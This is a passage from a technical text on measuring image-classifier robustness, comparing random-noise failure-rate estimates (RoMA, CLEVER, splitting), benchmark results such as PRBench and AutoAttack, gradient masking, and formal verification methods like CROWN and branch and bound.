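The program first tests whether the scores look normally distributed. On CIFAR-10, the scores passed this test for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. For the others, the program applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them look more normal, and tests again. If the scores still fail, it returns no result. With 1,000 draws per image and an L-infinity radius of 0.04, the program returned a result for 90.48% of the images and processed the whole set in 37 minutes.

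RoMA's 60% confidence threshold makes the result much more favourable than an ordinary failure rate. In one example, Levy and Katz report a robustness of 95.91% for scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The network always outputs an incorrect label if that label has more than 50% confidence, so by the same normal curve it mislabels at least 49% of the draws. RoMA leaves out most of these errors because their confidence is below 60%. Levy and Katz justify this by assuming that a safety-critical system warns its operator when confidence is low. For a system without such a warning, the ordinary failure rate is the appropriate measure.

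Estimates of very small failure rates also depend on a part of the normal curve beyond the highest score in the sample. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, while a failure rate of 10^-12 corresponds to a score seven standard deviations above it. Even if the scores were exactly normal, underestimating their standard deviation by 5% would turn a true rate of 10^-11 into an estimate of 10^-12. The normality test can't detect a small, separate group of failures that doesn't appear in the sample.

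Levy and Katz did not compare their estimates with counted failures. They could have done so with the samples they already had, because their average failure rates by class were high enough, ranging from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats.

### CLEVER and masked gradients

CLEVER estimates a distance instead of a failure rate. Its aim is a radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a limit on how fast the correct class can lose its lead. If it leads another class by 3 in the logits, and that lead can't shrink by more than 20 per unit of L2 distance, then no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can close the gap. In general the safe radius is

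(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j,

minimised over all other classes j, where f_c and f_j are the scores of the two classes and L_j is the largest size of the gradient of their difference within the ball. For L2 perturbations, the gradient's size is its L2 norm.

This formula is a proven lower bound if L_j is known, but computing L_j exactly takes too much computation for large networks. CLEVER samples random points in the ball in batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the maxima of samples, and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of L_j. A typical setting of 100 batches of 200 points takes 20,000 gradient calculations per class.

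Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that estimating a bound does not establish one. His example adds a layer that rounds pixel values to 255 steps before they reach an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounded value is constant except at the jumps, so almost every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the network's output as constant and gives the network a high score, even though the rounding barely changes the network's predictions.

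The theory behind CLEVER does not cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps have to be extremely narrow for the example to work on images. If they took up a fifth of each step, as in his illustration, about 600 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image would lie on a ramp at any sampled point, and CLEVER's samples would include large gradients.

Goodfellow's more practical concern is that rounding inside the computer can also turn small gradients into zeros. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

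Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they designed CLEVER for developers who can inspect the whole network. When computing gradients, such a developer can treat a rounding layer as if it passed its input through unchanged. They tried this on an ImageNet DenseNet, and the masking layers no longer raised the score. For the class the network ranked second, the average L2 CLEVER score was 0.142 without a masking layer, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

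This answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work if the user knew about the masking and removed it. The reply gives no way to detect unnoticed masking. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation where the network converts scores to probabilities. But units deeper in the network can still saturate.

The corrected score is not a lower bound for the network with the rounding layer either. With 3-bit colour, a tiny change that moves a pixel value across a threshold can change the rounded value by 0.125. A perturbation much smaller than 0.102 could therefore change many rounded values at once.

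The published average CLEVER scores were below the average distances found by attacks. On the DenseNet without masking, the average score was 0.142, while the attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.206. These averages are consistent with the score being a lower bound, but the score could still be too high for some images.

### Failure regions that the chains miss

Splitting can be badly wrong even when repeat runs agree. Suppose the margin rises gradually towards one failure region with a probability of 10^-12. Another region has a probability of 10^-7, but the correct class leads comfortably everywhere around it. With 10,000 starting images, the chance that any of them lands in the second region is only 0.1%. If none does, the first level cuts off the area around that region, and small steps cannot cross it. About 999 runs in 1,000 therefore give an estimate near 10^-12, which is too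 low by a factor of 100,000. The remaining run gives about 10^-4, so the estimator can be right on average even though almost every run is far too low.

On a plateau, the margin is the same over a large area, so splitting cannot use it to select images closer to failure. A plateau can appear when a program computes the margin from probabilities instead of logits. In single-precision arithmetic, the computed margin rounds to exactly −1 once the correct class's logit leads by about 17. Webb's procedure can then run indefinitely, because every image ties for the top tenth and the running estimate stops falling.

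A plateau is more dangerous in the 2021 test because it can lead the test to certify an image wrongly. Suppose q is 10^-6 and the margin is −1 everywhere outside the failure region. With a critical rate of 10^-10, the test proposes 2,560 perturbed images, and there is at least a 99.7% chance that none of them fails. If none fails, the program rejects every move because none improves the margin, but it still counts the iterations and certifies the image. A tester can catch this by recording how often the program accepts moves and how many different margins occur.

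### Checks before relying on an estimate

The program should first reproduce a known failure rate. Tit and colleagues used a linear margin, u·x − τ, where u is a fixed direction of length 1 and x is standard Gaussian noise. The failure rate is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds τ, so τ = 7.03 should give 10^-12. This test can find programming errors but doesn't show that the chains will work on a real network.

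On the real classifier, the tester can repeat the run with different random seeds and compare the logarithms of the estimates. Doubling the number of moves is a better way to detect slow chains, since runs with too few moves can all give estimates that are too low by a similar amount. If the estimate keeps rising with each doubling, the chains need more moves.

Plain sampling at a larger radius gives an independent check on the splitting estimate. If q is about 10^-4 there, a million draws give around 100 failures and a standard error of 10%. The tester can then reduce the radius in small steps and look for sudden drops in the splitting estimate. *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a newer rare-event estimator, also uses a million plain draws per MNIST image as its reference. That many draws provide a sound check for rates down to about 10^-5, but they can't confirm an estimate of 10^-12. *Non-Parametric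 Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the separate problem of estimating risk when the noise distribution is unknown.

An adversarial attack can help find isolated failure regions. If it finds a failure, the tester can start a chain there and gradually lower the level to see whether the chain reaches the images that splitting used. If the chain never reaches them, splitting may have missed that region. The attack's result should stay out of the estimate's starting sample, because it is not a random draw from the noise distribution and would make failures look more common than they are.

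## Why a classifier can pass noise tests and fail under attack

PRBench, the benchmark of training methods by Zhang and colleagues, tests the same networks with random noise and with attacks. These are three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of about 8/255 in both tests:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness (uniform noise) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
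|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

AutoAttack is a widely used set of strong attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard name for the step-by-step gradient attack described at the start.

The networks' noise scores differ by only two points, but their results under attack differ greatly. For the first two networks, AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for every image. Training on noise cut the failure rate under noise from 2.36% to 0.88% but gave no protection against attacks. A larger network did not help either. After standard training, ViT-Large (307 million parameters) had 98.46% clean accuracy and 99.3% probabilistic robustness, but its robust accuracy was also 0%.

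### Counting every image

PRBench leaves out images that the network misclassifies before noise is added. Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy accounts for these images and gives the share of all cases in which the label is right both before and after noise. At 8/255 this share is 92.6% for the standard network, 93.3% for the noise-trained one and 83.5% for the PGD network, even though the PGD network has the best noise score.

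Under stronger noise, the PGD network overtakes the standard one. At a radius of 0.08, the standard network is right in 72.3% of cases and the PGD network in 82.1%. At 0.12, the figures are 44.6% and 79.5%. On ImageNet-50, a set of larger photographs in 50 classes, the standard network is still ahead at 0.12, with 69.9% against 58.8%. Whether adversarial training reduces total errors under noise therefore depends on the images and the strength of the noise.

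### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

A classifier can pass noise tests and fail under attack even if its decision boundary near an image x is perfectly flat.

Let t be the L2 distance from x to the boundary, and let w be the direction straight towards it, scaled to an L2 length of 1. A perturbation δ changes the prediction if it moves the image at least t in that direction:

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d ≥ t.

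In uniform L-infinity noise, each δᵢ is uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, with mean 0 and variance ε²/3. The squares of the wᵢ add up to 1, so the sum on the left also has variance ε²/3. If no single term dominates, the sum is approximately normal. At ε = 8/255 its standard deviation is 0.0181. A boundary at t = 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations away, so noise crosses it about 1.7 times in 100 million draws.

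An attacker gives every δᵢ the same sign as wᵢ, so changing every pixel value by an amount a moves the image a · ‖w‖₁ towards the boundary. For a typical direction in 3,072 dimensions, ‖w‖₁ is about √(2d/π), or 44.2. To move the image by 0.1, the attacker needs a = 0.1/44.2, which is about 0.6/255, or a fourteenth of the noise radius.

The noise is large enough to reach the boundary, since its L2 size is about 1.0, ten times the distance t. But about half of its changes push away from the boundary and cancel most of the changes that push toward it, so nearly all of the movement runs parallel to the boundary.

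A change of 0.6/255 is less than one brightness level, so an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store it. The attacker can easily work around this by changing only the 29% of pixel values with the largest weights, each by one full level.

The same calculation for other distances gives:

| L2 distance to the boundary | Failure rate under noise of 8/255 | Deliberate change per value that suffices |
|---|---|---|
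| 0.02 | 13% | 0.12/255 |
| 0.05 | 0.29% | 0.29/255 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10^-8 | 0.58/255 |
| 0.2 | about 10^-28 | 1.2/255 |

Doubling the distance doubles the change an attacker needs, but it can reduce the failure rate by 20 orders of magnitude. An attack of 8/255 would easily succeed on all four images, but no ordinary sampling test would find a failure in the last two.

This steep fall also helps explain why a few images account for most failures under noise. For the standard ResNet-18, about 90% of the correctly labelled images had at most one failure in 100 draws, while 5% had more than ten. An average noise score depends mostly on how many images lie very close to the boundary.

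Noise is equally unlikely to undo an attack. If an attacker pushes the image 0.1 beyond the boundary, adding noise of 8/255 brings it back only 1.7 times in 100 million. The attack requires a change of about 1.2/255 per value, twice what is needed just to cross the boundary.

### The general result

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved a version of this comparison for every norm from L1 to L-infinity in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. Let R* be the distance from x to the boundary in the chosen norm. Let R_q be the smallest radius at which uniform noise from that norm's ball changes the prediction with probability at least q. For a linear classifier with weights w, and any q below a fixed constant,

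C₁(q) · F ≤ R_q / R* ≤ C₂(q) · F,

F = d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂.

Here p identifies the norm, and p′ is the number for which 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The multipliers C₁ and C₂ depend on q but not on the image. F measures how much larger random noise has to be than a deliberate perturbation.

In L2 the weights cancel and F is exactly √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. In L-infinity, F is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. For a random direction this is about 0.8 · √d, which gives the 44.2 in the previous calculation. In L1, F for a random direction is even larger, about √(2d · ln d), or 222 for a CIFAR image.

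Neural networks aren't linear, so the theorem needs the extra assumption that the boundary near x lies between two parallel planes, one slightly closer to x than the nearest boundary point and one slightly further away. If the planes' distances from x are (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times the distance to that point, the lower and upper bounds change by the same two factors.

The condition has to hold as far out as the noise reaches, which for a CIFAR image can be dozens of times the distance to the boundary. This is a strong assumption to make about a neural network, but the result still holds if a few points in the ball break the condition. Franceschi and colleagues also plotted cross-sections of a network's boundary along random directions and found them nearly flat. Random directions are the relevant ones for noise, but these plots don't show the rare directions that an attacker might find.

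They first tested the theory on a linear classifier, for which the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. The classifier separates the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 MNIST images, they searched for the radius at which 1.5% of noise draws changed the prediction. After they fitted one constant, a simple formula based on √d predicted the radius accurately for every norm they tried.

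The second test used VGG-19, a deep network for ImageNet photographs, on 200 images, and the formula was again accurate. This is the stronger evidence, because VGG-19 is far from linear and the constant from the digit experiment was kept unchanged. For L-infinity noise on a 224 by 224 image, the formula gives a noise radius about 158 times the size of the attack. The true ratio may be larger, because the distances to the boundary came from an attack, which can miss a closer failure.

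The prediction about rounding mentioned at the start comes from the same theory. In a test on 8,000 ImageNet images, VGG-19 gave most of them the same label when each colour value was rounded to 3 bits, which allows eight brightness levels.

### A classifier that uses one pixel

In L-infinity, the gap depends on how many pixel values influence the decision. Suppose a classifier uses only one value and changes its prediction when that value rises by more than a. F is then 1. Uniform noise of radius ε changes the prediction with probability (ε − a)/(2ε). When ε = 2a, this probability is 25%, so a handful of draws would expose the problem.

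If the decision depends equally on k values, F is √k. Even with 100 values, random noise has to be about ten times as large as an attack to have a similar effect.

For the one-pixel classifier, the gap between noise and attacks is still a factor of 55 in L2. In L1 it's a factor of 3,072, because random L1 noise almost never concentrates on a single value. A tester who finds close agreement between noise and attacks in L-infinity can't assume the same in L1 or L2.

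Trained networks are much closer to the random-direction case than to the single-pixel case. For a flat boundary, F in L-infinity equals the L2 distance to the boundary divided by the L-infinity distance. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Siedel, Gupta and Morozov attacked, the ratio of the mean distances is about 28, compared with 44 for a random direction and 1 for a single pixel.

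### Networks that look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared the effects of adversarial attacks and random noise on trained networks. They split three image collections into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a small network for each pair. For every correctly labelled image, they searched in a straight line along the gradient for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the label, up to a size of 5. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from L2 balls with up to ten times that radius. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks.

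These are results on test images. For the first three collections, each figure is the median over several pairs of classes:

| Images | Attack succeeds | Noise at 2 times the attack size | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
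| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

The noise columns show the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 draws caused an error, so the failure rates per draw are much lower. In one example with noise ten times the attack size, 4.15% of draws changed the label of a cat image and 0.2% changed the label of an aeroplane image.

Sutton and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound for flat boundaries. If the boundary is at distance t and the noise comes from an L2 ball of radius R, the failure rate is at most

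½ · (1 − t²/R²)^(d/2).

With R = 10t and 3,072 pixel values, the chance that a single draw fails should be at most about one in 10 million. The chance of seeing any failure in 2,000 draws should therefore be at most 0.02%, yet 40.57% of the CIFAR-10 images failed.

The most likely reason is that the attack searches along a single line, so it overestimates the distance to the boundary. If a flat boundary were at 63% of the measured distance, noise would cause errors on about 40% of the images. Curved boundaries could also contribute. The experiments confirm that random noise has to be much larger than an attack to cause an error, but they don't confirm the formula.

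Because d is in the exponent, the bound shrinks quickly as images get larger, and Sutton and colleagues conclude that a tester would need exponentially many draws to find a failure. This is true for noise of a fixed L2 size, which becomes fainter per pixel as the number of pixels grows, but not for L-infinity noise, where the change per pixel value is fixed. In the flat-boundary calculation for L-infinity noise, the failure rate depends on t and ε but not on d. They mention that this case needs care.

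They also describe a case in which noise does reveal the weakness. Each of two classes fills half of a ball, and the boundary is the flat surface where the halves meet. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, almost all points in the ball lie very close to any flat cut through its centre, at a distance of roughly 1/√d of the radius. If the noise is as large as the ball, about a quarter of the draws change the prediction for any d. But if the halves are a fixed distance apart, the failure rate falls towards zero as d increases.

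Sutton and colleagues conclude that the separation between the classes hides the weakness. The √d factor still applies in the first case, but the images are so close to the boundary that even noise √d times less effective than an attack can push them across it. A classifier with such small distances would be easy to attack and also do badly in an ordinary noise test.

Finally, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on random noise, sometimes with changes as large as the whole range from black to white. The noise hardly reduced the share of images open to attack, and strong noise damaged accuracy. This measure could miss a real improvement, because it counts any successful attack up to an L2 size of 5. If training moved the boundary from a distance of 1 to 2, the image would still count as open to attack. The result is therefore compatible with that of Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, who found that attack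 distances doubled after training with noise and other augmentation. It is also compatible with PRBench's results, where the noise-trained network still had a robust accuracy of 0%.

### Using stronger noise as a warning

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and others, 2019) argues that the error rate under larger noise predicts the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. If so, testers can use noise to check whether a classifier is likely to be vulnerable to attack without running one.

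For a flat boundary this follows from the earlier calculation in reverse. If uniform noise of radius ε fails with probability q, the boundary is at an L2 distance of

t = z · ε/√3,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. Suppose 1% of draws fail at a radius of 0.1. Then z is 2.33 and t is 0.134, so an attacker needs to change each value by only about 0.8/255. At the conventional radius of 8/255, noise would cause a failure about six times in 10^14 draws. A tester who used only that radius would find nothing, while a few thousand draws at 0.1 would reveal the problem.

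The tester can partly check whether the boundary is flat by measuring the same image at several radii. If it is flat, z · ε stays constant, so a failure rate of 1% at 0.1 should come with about 0.18% at 0.08 and 2.6% at 0.12. A clear mismatch means the formula for t is unreliable for this image, but a match is weaker evidence that the formula is reliable, because noise reaches only part of the boundary.

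The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to failure regions of any shape, including those without a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability q, and q is below 50%, then at least half of the noisy images lie within an L2 distance of σ · z of an error. This bound applies to the noisy images, and the clean image at the center can be much further from any error.

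For example, suppose the classifier is right everywhere within an L2 distance of 3.26 from the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with an L-infinity radius of 0.1 has an L2 size very close to 3.20, and about 1% of draws exceed 3.26 and fail. The flat formula gives a distance of 0.134 to the nearest failure, 24 times too small. This classifier would look fragile in the noise test but withstand every L2 attack smaller than 3.26.

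Results under heavy noise show that a single flat boundary sometimes describes real networks badly. Noise moves an image away from a flat boundary as often as towards it, so the failure rate can't exceed 50%. In PRBench, the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fails on 52.93% of draws at a noise level of 0.12. On CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset, the same architecture fails on 98.69%. Curvature or multiple boundaries could explain this, and in either case the formula can't recover the distance from such a high rate.

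The opposite error, where a classifier passes noise tests but fails under attack, is more dangerous. Suppose the failure region is a cone, like the wedge in the two-dimensional example, with its tip very close to the image. Even if the sides of the cone open at 45 degrees from its axis, it contains fewer than one in 10^460 of all directions in 3,072 dimensions. Larger noise doesn't help detect the failure, because the noise still has to point into the cone. An attack guided by gradients may nevertheless find the tip.

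A developer can create this situation without intending to. Training on noise corrects the errors that noise finds and may leave failures in rare directions untouched. PRBench's results on ImageNet-50 include a clear example (TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images):

| Training | Noise 8/255 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.12 | Robust accuracy |
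|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Gaussian noise | 99.24% | 96.43% | 94.21% | 91.03% | 0% |
| TRADES | 99.15% | 96.09% | 93.36% | 89.83% | 28.9% |

The noise-trained network scores better under noise at every radius, but attacks succeed on every image. Anyone who chose between these networks by their errors under stronger noise would choose the wrong one for a system that faces attackers.

A malicious developer could train a network to return a chosen label whenever an image contains a particular faint pattern. Random noise would practically never contain that pattern, at any noise radius.

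The inference of Ford, Gilmer and others is therefore most useful for ordinarily trained networks. Frequent errors at two or three times the required radius are a good reason to expect a successful attack, but a low error rate does little to rule one out, especially if the developer trained the network on similar noise.

### Whether robustness to noise needs its own training method

Zhang and colleagues tested six adversarial methods on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. All six scored above 99% under uniform noise at 8/255, and their scores fell slowly at larger radii. From this, they cautiously proposed a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target noise.

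The simplest such method is to add one random perturbation to each training image. A more elaborate one minimises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction of random perturbations with the highest loss, so the network learns mainly from those. PRBench draws 20 perturbations per image for this method.

AT-PR, a 2025 method, uses adversarial training to reduce failures under noise. It runs the PGD attack from several starting points and collects up to five failures per image. It estimates how far each failure is from the decision boundary and trains on the one deepest inside its failure region, because removing a large region should lower the failure rate more than removing a narrow one.

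PRBench also adds its own variant, KL-PGD. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's class probabilities, then trains on the correct label in the usual way.

These are the shares of all cases in which each ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is right both before and after uniform noise:

| Training | No noise | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
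| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

The case for the hypothesis is much weaker under this count. Training on Gaussian noise clearly beats PGD training up to a radius of 0.1 and equals it at 0.12. Its clean accuracy is also more than nine points higher. PRBench reports that adversarial training outperforms noise training under every distribution it tested, but that comparison excludes the images each network mislabels before noise is added.

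Simple noise training is also faster than adversarial training. One pass through the training images took 3 seconds with uniform noise, the same as standard training, and 22 to 36 seconds with the six adversarial methods.

The comparison probably understates what noise training can do, because PRBench trained its networks on noise with a radius of 8/255 and then tested them at up to 0.12, nearly four times as much. Someone who expected noise of 0.12 would train on stronger noise than 8/255. The networks that Siedel, Vock and colleagues trained on noise up to 0.07 lost almost no accuracy under noise of 0.106, although their networks and test differed from PRBench's.

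Results on CINIC-10 are more mixed. The ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise is right in 83.3% of cases at 8/255, compared with 74.9% for KL-PGD. At 0.12, KL-PGD does better, with 67.8% against 44.0%. Adversarial training seems to protect better against noise much stronger than the developer planned for, which helps if the noise in service is uncertain.

CVaR training, one of the elaborate methods, produced a worse network than training with plain uniform noise at every radius in the table, and each pass took 61 seconds, about 20 times as long. Its robust accuracy was 33.45% against a 20-step PGD attack but 0% against AutoAttack, so a tester who used only PGD would have overestimated its robustness.

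AT-PR has more balanced results, with a robust accuracy of 44.01% and better clean accuracy than PGD. But KL-PGD has slightly higher clean accuracy (87.55% against 86.35%) and robust accuracy (44.77%), and takes 27 seconds per pass instead of 160. AT-PR leads KL-PGD by less than a point on the noise scores that exclude mislabelled images, so its extra search for large failure regions provided very little benefit on this network.

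Zhang and colleagues also credit noise-based training with better generalisation from training images to test images. At 8/255, they report a gap of 11.4 points for PGD training and 4.83 for uniform-noise training. These gaps can't be differences between the published noise scores, because PGD training's noise score is 99.63% on test images and so can be at most 0.37 points higher on training images. The gaps make sense if they include images that the network mislabels without noise. In that case, they partly measure the ordinary loss of accuracy on new images, and are weaker evidence of whether robustness carries over.

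The choice of training method therefore depends mostly on whether anyone might attack the system. For a number-plate camera, training on noise alone is inadequate, because every noise-trained ResNet-18 and CVaR network with a published AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-50 had 0% robust accuracy. For the bottle sorter inside a factory, PGD training would lower clean accuracy by about ten points to protect against attacks that nobody is likely to make. Training on noise like that of the sorter's own camera is a better starting point.

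## Checking the worst case with attacks, proofs and smoothing

Random noise almost never points towards the nearest failure, so a claim about every perturbation in the ball needs evidence beyond random sampling. A tester can search for failures with an attack or try to prove that there are none. A developer can also change the classifier to take a majority vote over noisy copies of each image, a method that has its own proof of robustness.

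### Searching with gradients

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the gradient attack described at the start, begins at the clean image or at a random point in the ball. For an L-infinity ball, each update is

x_new = clip( x_old + a · sign(∇loss) ),

where ∇loss is the gradient of the loss and a is the step size. Every pixel value moves by a full step, and the clip brings it back to within ε of the original and into the range from 0 to 1. For L2, the program divides the gradient by its L2 size instead of taking signs, and shrinks the total perturbation if it exceeds ε. A typical test at a radius of 8/255 might use steps of 2/255, 20 updates and several random starts.

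A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can check it, without trusting the attack, by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier once. The check should use the product's own software, since different programs round differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of this check. The perturbed input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the failure condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

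A failed attack shows only that the search found no misclassified image. The search may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss or started in the wrong part of the ball. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

### False passes from masked gradients

Masked gradients, which can mislead CLEVER, can also make an attack fail. For example, a developer could multiply all of a network's logits by 1,000. The predictions stay the same, but a gap of 0.2 between the top two logits becomes 200. The usual loss depends on the class probabilities, and the second class now has a probability of about 10^-87, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. If that point was chosen at random, the attack has tested only one sample of random noise.

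AutoAttack is much harder to fool in this way. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as an ensemble of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using a ratio of differences between logits. In its simplest form, the ratio is the correct class's lead divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 it is 2/4, and multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

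*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust networks. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than no defence.

AutoAttack can miss failures too. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. A tester designs an adaptive attack around one defence. A real attacker would do the same, so testers should plan to run an adaptive attack on any system that someone has a reason to fool.

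A few quick checks can expose a broken attack. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, and the classifier can give that image only one label. The true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is therefore at most 10%. If the classifier is still correct on more than 10% of images after the attack, the attack isn't working. Something is also wrong if random noise causes errors on images where the attack found none.

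Automatic detectors help find masking, but they can miss it. The detector in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have masking. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 62% to almost 100%.

### The best scores under attack

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 65.87% in late 2020. CodeSOTA's benchmark list *Adversarial Robustness* gives 71.1% for a network from 2023. The current record must be at least that high, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places a different network, a WideResNet-94-16, first on the leaderboard in June 2026. *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust networks in this category in July 2026, the newest from 2024.

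For an L2 radius of 0.5, the best score in late 2020 was 80.53%. *VanillaBench* counted only 20 networks in that category, so researchers have studied it much less.

Published AutoAttack scores do not always come from the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and reports scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Leaving out an attack can only raise a score, so readers should check that an "AutoAttack" figure used all four.

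### Proving that no failure exists

A proof has to cover every perturbation at once. Interval bound propagation does this by computing the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the L-infinity radius is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The network has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which return zero when their input is negative:

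h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The correct class scores h₁ − h₂, and the other class always scores 0.58. On the clean image, the correct class scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it leads by 0.22.

Within the ball, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The interval bound on the correct score is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is below 0.58, so the proof fails. But the classifier is robust here. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no single image has both.

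A method called CROWN gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. It encloses the neuron between straight lines. The input of h₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and over that range h₂ never exceeds 0.75 · (x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. Substituting this line for h₂ shows that the correct score is at least

0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075,

which is never lower than 0.55. That is much closer to 0.58, but still not enough.

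Branch and bound finishes the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. Both lower bounds are above 0.58, so no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction.

Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided neurons could produce about 10^15 of them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Katz and others that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with network size, and most computer scientists expect that no method avoids this. Verification tools therefore depend on bounds good enough to settle most cases early.

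α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, with results presented on 24 July. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and works through many cases at once on a graphics processor. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned zero, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The benchmarks included VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters, and a vision transformer. Tools could not necessarily prove every property of a benchmark network within the time limit.

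Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the product rounds the result of every operation. The proven lead of 0.02 in the example is far larger than ordinary rounding errors in so small a network, but a lead of 0.0000001 may not be. The tester should therefore check the size of the proven lead as well as its sign.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool proves robustness at a stated radius. The network's true robust accuracy at that radius is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

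De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained networks specifically so that proofs would succeed. The training loss mixes the network's lead under attack with the lead that interval bounds can guarantee, and an extra term pulls its internal features towards those of an adversarially trained network. These are the averages for L-infinity perturbations:

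| Images and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
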